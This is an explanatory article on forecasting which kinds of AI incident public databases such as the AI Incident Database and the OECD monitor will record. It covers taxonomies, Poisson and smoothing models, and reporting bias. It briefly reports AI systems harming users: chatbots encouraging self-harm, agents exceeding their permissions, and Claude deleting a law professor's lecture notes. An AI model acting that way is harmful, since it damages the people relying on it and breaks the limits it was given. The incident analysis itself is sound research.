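# Forecasting the kind of AI incident when its timing cannot be predicted

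## AI incidents, their kinds, and the records kept of them

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial-intelligence system plays a part in harming people, property or the environment. Several organisations keep public records of such events. Researchers use these records and other evidence, such as tests of AI systems before release, to forecast what kind of incident is likely to come next, even when nobody can predict when it will happen.

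The kind of an AI incident and its date are separate questions. An Australian woman at her first appointment with a urologist agreed to let AI software, a so-called medical scribe, transcribe the conversation. The software reportedly added to her record the false claim that she took psychedelic mushrooms. This was a transcription error, with no intent to harm and no attack on the system. The incident could be dated to the day of the appointment or the day the patient learned of the error. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported the case on 14 August 2026, and the AI Incident Database listed it as incident 1695 five weeks later. All of these dates could shift by a year without changing the kind of incident.

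### Basic terms

An incident's kind is the category of failure or harm someone assigns it to, such as misuse for fraud or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) exceeding its permissions. The mix is the share of each kind among all incidents in a period.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, or caused much less than it might have. Suppose a caller with a cloned voice persuades someone to make a bank transfer, and a bank employee stops it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, call this "near harm" and include it in the database because the intervention came from outside the system. They usually exclude cases in which a built-in safeguard worked. When a robot moves dangerously, the event qualifies if a worker cuts the power, but normally not if the robot's own fault detection shuts it down.

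A base rate is the share of past cases in a defined set, called the reference class, that are of a given kind. For example, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page covers 988 incidents, of which 283 fall under malicious use, so the base rate of malicious use in that reference class is about 29%. The figure would almost certainly be different if the reference class included only incidents in hospitals.

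Exposure is the amount of use a system gets, in miles, queries or agent runs. Dividing incidents by exposure gives a rate, which can fall while the count rises. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots to seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how many of those were harmful because the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the total rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to a third. These estimates are rough because the team applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. Under the team's own error model, the probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell is only 59%.

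Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of a hundred events, about thirty of them should happen. Waiting for the events takes time, so researchers sometimes test a method with a hindcast, a forecast of a past period that uses only data from before that period.

### Who keeps the records

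The AI Incident Database (AIID) went public in late 2020. McGregor (2021), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, explained that it was needed because companies kept making the same mistakes, as the field had no collective memory of its failures. Individuals kept lists in Google Docs and on GitHub, but a developer with a particular product in mind had to go through them link by link. With a searchable archive, a company about to launch a translation feature could look up "translate" and find the case of a social-media user who was arrested after his "good morning" was translated as "attack them".

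AIID was modeled on aviation's records, where an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life and an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of one. A cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns them. Investigators examine both, and their findings go into a shared database. McGregor attributes part of the safety of air travel to this practice; deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. AIID also keeps a shared archive that includes close calls, but it uses "incident" for both harm and near harm. Its numbered entries are modeled on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list in computer security, which gives each software flaw a single identifier for everyone to use.

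AIID follows aviation's model but has no equivalent of aviation's investigators. Its editors work from news articles, court filings and similar documents, and Atherton and McGregor state that the entries record public allegations, which AIID does not adjudicate. Most uses of AI also lack a measure of use equivalent to passenger miles.

The Responsible AI Collaborative is now the steward of the AI Incident Database, according to the database's *Contact and Follow* page. Anyone may submit a report. Editors then check five things: there is a specific event, an AI system is identifiable, the system helped to cause the event, harm or credible near harm followed, and at least one source supports the essentials. To judge causation, they ask whether the same harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI. Chatbot outages and model errors confined to the laboratory normally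 fail these tests. Editors put hazards without an event, such as a research paper on a theoretical attack, in a separate category called "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) traces this category to a backlog of submissions that did not meet the definition of an incident.

The editors add a later lawsuit or fine to the existing entry. They date an incident by when it happened where they can, and by publication only as a last resort. This choice affects yearly counts because old cases keep being added. In one week of September 2026, the new entries included a Kansas police lieutenant's arrest from 2022 and a knife attack in Zürich from 2024.

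AIID held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025 and 1,460 when Mengesha and colleagues counted in 2026. By September 2026 its incident numbers had reached 1697, though there may be slightly fewer live entries because editors retire duplicates. Only 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, and most of these contributors apparently submit what they happen to read.

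The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) is far larger, with about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. An expert group of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, develops it. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure. A news-monitoring service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI. A small language model removes the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest as incident, hazard or unrelated. The models then label the individual articles too, and each group gets the most common label among its articles. The published procedure has no step for a human editor.

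The OECD requires actual harm for an incident, while a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one. In practice, "hazard" covers much more than near misses. The monitor's hazards for 10 November 2026 included a German official's prediction that AI would eliminate 800,000 jobs over fifteen years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. AIID's guide excludes such forecasts unless they stem from a concrete event. The distinction between hazards and actual harm is also unclear. When Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes and he later recovered them, the monitor classified the event as an incident, although it could equally be called a near miss.

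AIM also counts some events more than once, because it adds articles to an event for only four days and will probably list later ones as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

The third record, the AIAAIC Repository, takes its name from "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies". According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* entry, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and is now an independent public resource. Anyone can propose an entry through AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* form, and reviewers check it against the repository's criteria. The repository defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public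 and "causes or potentially causes harm". It also accepts controversies, such as a backlash against a company's secrecy about an algorithm. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to incidents, drew 1,478 entries from the repository, which is the best recent figure for its size.

The fourth, the *AI Incident Tracker* from the MIT (Massachusetts Institute of Technology) AI Risk Initiative, classifies AIID's reports by risk, cause and severity of harm. It covers 1,600 incidents and uses a language-model system from the company Arcola AI to classify them. Because the tracker collects no events of its own, it also lacks whatever AIID's contributors missed.

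Adding up the four totals would count some incidents more than once, because the tracker depends entirely on AIID and the same event can appear in several repositories. All of them also mainly cover what the press reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures, produces a joint count by pooling AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. It excludes AIM events without actual harm and uses a language model to judge which records describe the same incident, arriving at 1,901 incidents. In doubtful cases it keeps records separate, because wrongly merging two records would erase an incident, while failing to merge them would only leave a duplicate.

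### Sorting by cause and by harm

Counting AI incidents by kind requires a list of kinds, and several exist. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes taxonomies of cause from taxonomies of harm. Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is a taxonomy of cause. Its users record the system's purpose (such as face recognition), the technology it ran on and the technical fault that led to the misbehaviour, and they mark each label as "known" or "potential".

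The AI Harm Framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, classifies incidents by the harm involved. Users first decide whether the harm is tangible (observable injury, loss or damage) or intangible, and whether it has occurred or may yet occur. They then choose a category such as physical health, financial loss or human rights.

MIT's researchers offer both types. Their causal taxonomy has three fields: whether a human or the AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Their domain taxonomy has seven headings:

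1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors and misuse
5. human-computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The seven domains are only partly a taxonomy of harm, although Sidhu and colleagues classify them as one. Discrimination is a harm people suffer, but "malicious actors" refers to who caused the harm, and "failures and limitations" refers to defects in the system. Deepfake fraud falls under the fourth domain because a malicious actor committed it, regardless of what the victim lost.

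The medical-scribe case might be classified as follows. The labels are illustrative, and the GMF entries on technology and fault are guesses that its users would mark "potential".

| Taxonomy | Basis of sorting | The medical-scribe incident |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal, technology, technical fault | Transcription; speech recognition, perhaps with a language model; text without basis in the conversation |
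| MIT causal | Cause, intent, timing | AI; unintentional; after deployment |
| CSET | Type of harm, and whether it has occurred | Intangible harm that occurred; possible physical harm if a doctor relies on the false entry |
| MIT domains | Area of risk | Domain 7, as a lack of capability, or domain 3, as false information |

An incident can fit more than one label even within one taxonomy. Both MIT labels in the last row fit, and the choice between them affects the base rates. The AI Incident Database has 253 incidents under lack of capability or robustness and 105 under false or misleading information. The patient's distress is awkward to classify for a different reason. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* sets out the tracker's severity scale, which has ten categories based on CSET's work and three that the tracker's makers added, including psychological harm.

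In a second case, a legal drafting tool invents a court decision, and a lawyer files it. The cause is close to that of the scribe's error, since in both cases the software produces a false statement that somebody then puts on record, but the harms have little in common. In a third, a man spreads a fake video that shows a neighbour using drugs. The harm resembles the patient's, a false and damaging claim about a person, but the cause is malice and the video software worked as designed, so GMF's field for technical faults is of little help.

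AIID lets different organisations maintain their own classifications side by side, because McGregor saw no prospect of agreement on a single list for a technology used in every setting. Sidhu and colleagues report that none of these taxonomies has been applied to every incident in the database. Other groups have drawn up further lists. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses 14 thematic clusters. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) proposes a taxonomy that draws on a large repository of incidents and is meant for the general public as well as specialists. Some kinds of incident remain hard to count under any of these lists. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) finds that AIM, AIAAIC and the MIT tracker have no explicit field for how an AI agent went wrong,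 so a researcher who wants the base rate of agents exceeding their permissions has to read the entries one by one.

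## Why the kind can be forecast when the date cannot

Suppose a group of hospitals uses AI software to transcribe consultations and schedule operations, and that on average transcription errors harm three patients a year and scheduling errors harm one. The date of the next harmful error is hard to predict. There is a 10% chance that it happens within ten days and a 10% chance that it takes about seven months or longer. But whenever it happens, it is three times as likely to be a transcription error as a scheduling error.

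Other safety-critical fields have long forecast incidents, but in AI even the analysis of past incidents is at an early stage, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The mathematics behind the hospital example is simple, but AI incidents only partly meet its assumptions.

### Independent kinds with steady rates

The usual model for such events is the Poisson process, in which events happen independently of one another at a steady average rate, λ (lambda). The hospitals have two such processes, transcription errors at a rate of λ₁ = 3 a year and scheduling errors at a rate of λ₂ = 1 a year.

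If a system averages three transcription errors and one scheduling error in a year of 8,760 hours, the probability of a transcription error in any one hour is about 3/8,760 and the probability of a scheduling error is about 1/8,760. The probability of either is therefore about 4/8,760. If an error occurs in that hour, the probability that it is a transcription error is 3/8,760 divided by 4/8,760, or 3/4. The length of the period cancels out, and the calculation doesn't depend on the time since the last error. With any number of kinds, the probability that the next incident is of kind k is λ_k / Σλ, where λ_k is the rate of kind k and Σλ is the sum of all the rates.

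*Poisson Processes*, a textbook chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare, gives the same result in another form. If a single process produces four errors a year and the flip of a biased coin determines the kind of each one, this is mathematically the same as two separate processes. The coin's odds don't depend on when an error occurs, and they can also be used to forecast more than one error. Each error has a 3/4 chance of being a transcription error, so the chance that the next four all are is (3/4)⁴, or about 32%.

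Real software does not fail at perfectly random moments. But when many independent processes each contribute only a little to the total number of events, the total behaves approximately like a Poisson process even if none of the individual processes does, because events close together in time usually come from different sources. AI incidents involve a great many products, most of which probably cause few incidents, so the approximation is reasonable as long as the products fail independently.

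The rates need not be constant or even known. Suppose the hospitals start to use both programs more, and every error rate rises by the same unknown factor c. The probability of kind k becomes cλ_k / Σcλ, and c cancels, so c affects when the next error occurs but not the probability of each kind. This helps because the overall rate of AI incidents is hard to predict. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. A forecaster who did not expect this growth would have been wrong about the dates, but could still have been right about the mix of kinds if all kinds had grown at the same pace.

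### Sizes without dates in earthquake forecasting

Earthquake forecasters are in a similar position. No scientist has ever predicted the date, place and magnitude of a major earthquake, according to the US Geological Survey's page *PubTalk 1/2018 — ShakeAlert* (2018). But the agency does forecast how often earthquakes of different sizes will occur. In California, it expects one of around magnitude 6.7 every 6.3 years on average, and puts the chance of one of magnitude 8 or more within 30 years at about 7%.

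The standard model of aftershocks treats the timing of earthquakes separately from their size. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, write the rate of earthquakes of magnitude m at time t as the product λ(t) × s(m). The factor λ(t) jumps after each earthquake, because earthquakes trigger others, and then declines. The factor s(m) does not change over time, and typically falls about tenfold with each additional unit of magnitude. After a large shock, earthquakes of every size may be a hundred times as frequent as usual, but still only about one in a hundred of those above magnitude 4 will exceed magnitude 6. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) applies this model to next-day forecasts, with a single distribution of sizes for all times and places.

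λ(t) plays the same part here as the unknown factor c in the hospitals. It makes the timing uncertain and leaves the mix of sizes alone.

Forecasts of the mix can still be wrong, and USGS has revised its own. In its previous assessment, from 2008, it estimated that an earthquake of around magnitude 6.7 would happen every 4.8 years and that there was a 4.7% chance of one of magnitude 8 or more in 30 years. The newer assessment forecasts fewer of the smaller earthquakes and a higher chance of the largest, because it allows for earthquakes that rupture several faults at once.

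### A worked example with the incidents of 2024

Nobody knows the rates λ_k, so forecasters estimate them from past counts. The table shows AIID's incidents for 2023 and 2024 in MIT's seven domains. Later additions to the database may have changed these figures.

| Domain | 2023 | 2024 | Share in 2024 | Share after adding one case per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 19 | 26 | 12.1% | 12.2% |
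| Privacy and security | 14 | 12 | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Misinformation | 31 | 40 | 18.6% | 18.5% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 39 | 83 | 38.6% | 37.8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7 | 10 | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 5 | 4 | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 34 | 40 | 18.6% | 18.5% |
| Total | 149 | 215 | 100% | 100% |

If the mix of incidents is the same as in 2024, the next incident in the database has a 38.6% chance (83/215) of being misuse by malicious actors. The forecast covers recorded incidents rather than all incidents that occur, because the press reports some kinds more than others. Chance alone makes the figure uncertain by about six points in either direction, since it is based on only 215 incidents. The forecast is more definite for a longer run of incidents, as the probability that none of the next ten is misuse is below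 1%.

Every domain in this table had at least one incident in 2024. If a domain had none, its raw share would be zero, and the forecaster would be treating such an incident as impossible because none had occurred in one year. A common solution, called smoothing, is to add one imaginary incident to each domain before calculating the shares. Misuse then gets 84/222, or 37.8%, and a domain with no incidents would get about half a percent.

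Statisticians call the result a Dirichlet-multinomial estimate. "Multinomial" refers to counts that come from repeated draws among a fixed list of kinds. The Dirichlet distribution describes what the forecaster believes about the mix before seeing any data. If n_k is the number of real incidents of kind k, N the number of all real incidents, and α_k the number of imaginary ones of kind k, the estimate is

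(n_k + α_k) / (N + Σα).

Adding one imaginary incident per domain is equivalent to assuming at the start that every possible mix is equally likely. The estimate is then a weighted average of the domain's share of real incidents, with a weight of 215, and an even split of one seventh per domain, with a weight of 7. Smoothing hardly matters with so many real incidents, but it matters a good deal in small samples. With only ten incidents, four of them misuse, it would lower the share of misuse from 40% to 5/17, or 29%.

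### Kinds that nobody has recorded yet

Smoothing requires a complete list of kinds, since nobody can add an imaginary case to a kind they have not thought of. The Good–Turing estimate accounts for kinds missing from the list. It puts the chance that the next incident is of a new kind at approximately the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents.

Suppose someone sorts the 215 incidents of 2024 into much narrower kinds than MIT's domains and finds that 30 kinds (an invented figure) have only one incident each. The chance that the next incident is of a kind not yet on the list is then 30/215, or 14%.

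The number of kinds seen only once can be used to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. If the 215 incidents are put in random order, the last one is of a new kind only if no other incident shares its kind. This is true of 30 of the 215 incidents, so the probability is 14%. Applying this figure to the 216th incident assumes that it is as likely to be of a new kind as the 215th was.

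The same reasoning lowers the estimated shares of the rare kinds, since some probability must go to new kinds. If 12 kinds have two incidents each, the last incident in the random order has a 24 in 215 chance of belonging to a kind with exactly one earlier incident. So the 30 kinds seen once should together get about 11%, or 0.37% each, rather than the 0.47% each would get from a simple count of one incident in 215.

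Good–Turing does not indicate what the new kind will be. It is also sensitive to clerical errors. If a database lists the only incident of a kind twice, that kind no longer counts as seen once, and the estimate falls. If an editor gives an incident of a familiar kind a new label, the estimate rises.

### Where the argument fails

Between 2023 and 2024, a common factor approximated growth well in six domains but poorly in the largest, misuse by malicious actors. Misuse incidents more than doubled, from 39 to 83, while incidents in the other six domains together grew by only 20%, from 110 to 132. A forecast for 2024 based on the 2023 mix would have put misuse at 26% of incidents, but it made up 39%. Among the other six domains, the mix hardly changed. System failures went from 31% of these incidents to 30%, and misinformation went from 28% to 30%.

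If one kind of incident keeps growing faster than the rest, the ratio of its incidents to all others rises by a similar factor every year. For misuse, this ratio went from 39:110 to 83:132, a factor of almost 1.8. Another year at this pace would bring misuse to 53% of all incidents, although two years are a poor basis for a trend. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which covers a longer period, reports that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. It cautions that these patterns are only indicative.

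Unequal growth among the kinds of incident also makes the date matter again. This year's mix of kinds is a reasonable guide to an incident that happens next month. But a rare and serious incident may be three years away, and the forecaster then needs the mix for a year they can't identify in advance.

One incident can also trigger others. A fraudster whose cloned voice fools one bank customer will probably try it on the next, and other criminals may copy the method. Suppose frauds and medical errors each arise spontaneously ten times a year, and each fraud directly triggers 0.5 more frauds on average, while medical errors trigger none. Zhuang and Sornette's formula for aftershocks divides the spontaneous rate by one minus the average number of events that each event triggers. This gives 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 frauds a year, so two thirds of all incidents are frauds in the long run. Unlike in the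 Poisson model, the time since the last incident now helps to forecast the kind. Just after a wave of frauds, the next incident is very likely to be another fraud, but after a long quiet period earlier frauds are no longer triggering new ones, so the next incident is equally likely to be either kind.

Seismologists have debated whether something similar happens with the sizes of earthquakes. In July 2026 Zhuang and Sornette still considered the question open. Four months later, Sornette and Petrillo (2026), in *Earthquake magnitude dependence*, published evidence that the size of a triggered earthquake depends on the size of its trigger. They took the times and places of 9,568 earthquakes in Southern California from 2019 to 2022 as given and compared several rules for forecasting the magnitudes. The best rule gives triggered earthquakes a higher chance of being close to their trigger in size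 than the usual law does. It beat a version of the usual law by 94.5 nats, a unit for differences in log probability. This is overwhelming evidence in total, but the rule gave each observed magnitude a probability only about 1% higher on average. Assuming a fixed mix of sizes was therefore wrong, but it made forecasts only slightly less accurate.

This problem is probably worse for AI incidents, because a copied scam is nearly always of the same kind as the original. Counting outbreaks instead of incidents partly fixes it. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, events always arrive in pairs, which violates the definition of a Poisson process, but counting each pair as one event satisfies the definition again. If the 83 cases of misuse in 2024 came from, say, 30 separate campaigns, the forecaster would have 30 independent observations of misuse and should be less confident than if all 83 cases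 were independent.

An incident may also make others of its kind less likely, by leading people to add safeguards. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents that AIID recorded between 2014 and early 2025. After fatal accidents involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018, incidents surged, then returned to their usual level within six to twelve months. Uber had suspended all its autonomous driving immediately after its accident. A forecast based on the months just after either accident would have been too high. The evidence is thin, though. More than half of the months had no incidents, and AIID's monthly counts are only weakly related to the collisions that companies must report to California's motor-vehicle department. Some of the decline may also be due to the press losing interest.

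Abraham and colleagues found no such recovery for deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Nobody can recall software that anonymous users have already copied thousands of times, whereas a regulator can stop a company's cars. Deepfake incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After adjusting for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software, the team dated the change to March 2022 and linked it to the release of better tools. The risk then stayed high for 43 months, until the data ended. The date is uncertain because the team measured popularity by the "stars" that users gave eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, a crude substitute for actual use. The team also found the break in hindsight, while a forecaster in early 2022 would have had five years of data in which deepfake incidents were rare.

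A new capability can also create kinds of incident that no past sample could have contained. Good–Turing does not account for these, because it covers only kinds that were already possible but had not occurred, and it assumes that the next incident arises under the same conditions as earlier ones. Before anyone could clone a voice from a short recording, the number of kinds seen once contained no information about voice-cloning fraud. Such changes can be large. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents, after a steep rise since 2022. To anticipate such changes, a forecaster needs evidence about what new systems can do, which past incidents do not provide.

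### Broad kinds and narrow kinds

How often a new kind of incident appears depends partly on how finely the list divides incidents. Voice-cloning fraud was new as a narrow kind, but under MIT's seven domains it was another case of misuse by malicious actors. No domain in the table has exactly one incident, so Good–Turing gives a probability of zero that the next incident falls outside the list. If every incident were described in full detail, each would be the only one of its kind, and the estimate would rise to 100%. An estimate of the chance of a new kind therefore means little without the list used to make it.

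Broad kinds of incident are easier to forecast because they have more cases. As a rule of thumb, a count varies by chance by about its square root. The count of 83 misuse cases is therefore uncertain by about 9, or 11%, while the count of 4 cases of socioeconomic and environmental harm is uncertain by 2, or 50%. MIT also divides its domains into 24 subdomains. The 215 incidents average about nine per subdomain, and a count of nine is uncertain by a third. But the incidents are spread very unevenly, so some subdomains have almost none. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the overwhelming majority of system failures are in one subdomain, lack of capability or robustness. Most of the recent incidents with malicious actors are frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and very few are cyberattacks.

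A forecast of broad kinds of incident can be accurate without being very informative. Zhuang and Sornette define predictability as the reduction in uncertainty compared with complete randomness. They measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, which is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The entropy is 2.81 bits for seven equally likely domains and 2.35 bits for the 2024 mix, so knowing the mix reduces uncertainty about as much as ruling out two of the seven domains.

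A bank can't do much with a forecast that the next incident has a 39% chance of being misuse, because its response depends on the kind of misuse. If it expects cloned voices, it can have staff call customers back before large transfers, whereas forged identity papers require better checks when people open accounts. A forecast that specific would be more useful, but a year's records may contain only a few cases of each kind, and adding details such as the country or the type of customer leaves even fewer.

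One compromise is to forecast in two steps. The forecaster first estimates the chance that the next incident involves misuse, here 38.6% (83 of 215 incidents), and then the share of misuse that involves cloned voices. If that share were 10% (an invented figure), the chance that the next incident involves misuse of a cloned voice would be 3.9%. The second estimate is based on only the 83 cases of misuse, but an error in it doesn't affect the first. If 83 cases are too few, the forecaster can add cases from other years or related kinds of fraud, if they are similar enough to belong in the same reference class.

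## How reporting distorts the mix of incidents in databases

AIID recorded 83 cases of misuse by malicious actors in 2024, but nobody knows how many occurred. A forecast based on such counts may correctly predict what kind of incident the database will record next but not what kind will happen next. The size of this difference depends mainly on whether some kinds of incident are more likely than others to be recorded.

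### Three factors in one count

The number of incidents of a given kind in a database is the product of three factors:

recorded count = rate per use × exposure × reporting rate

Suppose that in one year criminals commit 1,000 phone frauds with cloned voices, and employers' screening software wrongly rejects 1,000 job applications. Half of the frauds reach a database, because the victims notice the loss and complain. Only one in twenty wrongful rejections does, because applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. The database then contains 500 frauds and 50 wrongful rejections, so fraud makes up 91% of the recorded incidents even though the two kinds are equally common.

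If both reporting rates were one in twenty, the database would hold 50 cases of each kind and the mix would be correct. A low reporting rate therefore doesn't distort the mix if it is the same for every kind, because it cancels out, as a common growth factor does.

A change in reporting can also look like a change in the mix of incidents. If journalists become interested in hiring software and the reporting rate for wrongful rejections rises to one in five, the database will hold 200 of them instead of 50. Their share will rise from 9% to 29%, even though neither the software nor its use has changed.

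### Why reporting rates differ

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages an incident must pass through to appear in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and make a record. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

Differences at each stage multiply. If incidents of one kind have an 80% chance of passing each stage, 26% of them end up in the database. At 50% per stage, only 1.6% do. (Both percentages are invented.)

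Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to over-represent sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking victims who can draw attention to it. Their example of harm that databases are likely to miss is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

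Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 generative AI incidents from AIID and AIAAIC by hand in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents, while failed safety guardrails contributed to only 13. The team suspects that deepfakes are over-represented because they are sensational and easy to understand. Flaws in design and development are probably under-represented, since companies don't have to publish what they find in their own tests. Employees who use AI without permission also tend to hide it. Harms that build up over years, such as a loss of critical thinking, have no single event for a database to record. These explanations are plausible, but the 499 incidents can't show how many others are missing.

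### A test against California's collision reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where AIID can be checked against a more complete record. California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year, with penalties for those that don't. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with AIID's 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents. They say the two records overlap for 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

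AIID had at most four incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Late reporting doesn't explain the weak correlation, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised it to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

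The team also assigned each month to one of six phases modeled on those of an epidemic, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". A fixed rule chose the phase from the level of the count and its recent trend. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa expresses such agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

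Part of the disagreement comes from the method. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the rule puts those months in a separate phase that never occurs in California's record, so the two records could agree in at most 39 months. They agreed in 13, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

The team also searched both records for lasting shifts in the average count. It found five in California's record and three in AIID's, and only two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024. The records also diverged after Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, when one had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in California's record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But AIID's count was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which the team attributes to press coverage.

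Some of the mismatch is due to scope. AIID's 75 incidents include events outside California, events involving Tesla cars under human supervision, and one involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. California's reports cover only collisions on the state's roads.

Abraham and colleagues believe that expert readers can recover some of what the statistics miss. They set aside the Tesla incidents and read the other reports for signs that companies were putting more cars on the road. Three events stood out: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 and the dragging accident. They say this reading reveals shifts in California's record that the statistical analysis of AIID did not detect. If they mean the shifts of December 2021 and August 2023, as they presumably do, the dates are off by six months and two months. The readers were also members of the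 team, whose paper analyses California's record as well, so the test was neither blind nor independent. They acknowledge that their reading identifies changes in how widely the cars were used, rather than in how dangerous they were.

The comparison tests trends within one kind of incident, not the mix across kinds. AIID could follow every rise and fall in collisions and still give them twice their true share of incidents, or miss those changes and still get the share right over ten years. Testing the mix would require complete records of at least two kinds of incident.

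A very rough comparison of two kinds is still possible. California's record contains 793 collisions. Even if all 75 of AIID's incidents were among them, AIID would have fewer than one in ten of them. For chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 AIID entries for 2025 and estimated 4 million harmful conversations in the United States, or about one entry per 330,000 conversations. Collisions and conversations are hardly comparable units, since most of these conversations presumably led to no injury. But reporting rates can evidently differ by much more than the factor of ten in the example of fraud and hiring software.

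### Deepfakes, where no complete record exists

No authority counts deepfakes the way California counts collisions, so Abraham and colleagues had to estimate exposure and press attention themselves for the 296 deepfake incidents that AIID recorded between March 2017 and September 2025. They modeled the expected monthly number of incidents from the popularity of deepfake software, Google searches for "deepfake" and a trend over time. They then looked for lasting shifts in the gap between actual and expected counts and found the break in March 2022. AIID recorded fewer than 0.5 deepfake incidents a month before the break and 6.5 a month after it.

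The model uses Google searches as a proxy for public attention, which affects the reporting rate. When searches were one standard deviation higher (a typical month's distance from the average), it predicted 88% more incidents. If this is accurate, attention explains much of the rise in recorded deepfakes. But the estimate is uncertain and could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

The weakest part of the analysis is its measure of exposure, GitHub stars, which are more like bookmarks than records of use and don't cover commercial apps. The team also had to assume how fast old stars lose relevance, and chose a half-life of two years. When it tested other half-lives, the break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. When it divided the series into more segments, the main jump came in January 2023, when the raw counts also surged. The proposed cause is doubtful too, because the paper links the March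 2022 break to the face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion, but according to its own appendix, Roop triggered a "viral explosion" in 2023.

Conclusions about whether deepfakes are becoming riskier per use depend on this measure. From February to September 2025, AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than ever before. But the stars had multiplied too, so the adjusted risk was close to its long-term average. The team leaves open whether the risk had really returned to normal or the stars had grown faster than the incidents. Three standard methods also gave very different forecasts of the number of incidents, which the team adjusted only for late reports: 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 a month for the following year.

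### Late reports and repeated reports

Some kinds of incident take longer than others to reach the database. In Abraham and colleagues' data, the average delay was 170 days for autonomous vehicles but 17 days for deepfakes since 2021, half of which were recorded within a day. AIID's records for recent months therefore contain nearly all the deepfakes they ever will, but only some of the vehicle incidents. If ten of each happened every month, and deepfakes entered the database at once but vehicle incidents took six months, the record for the past year would contain 120 deepfakes and 60 vehicle incidents. Deepfakes would make up two thirds of the record, although they were half of the incidents.

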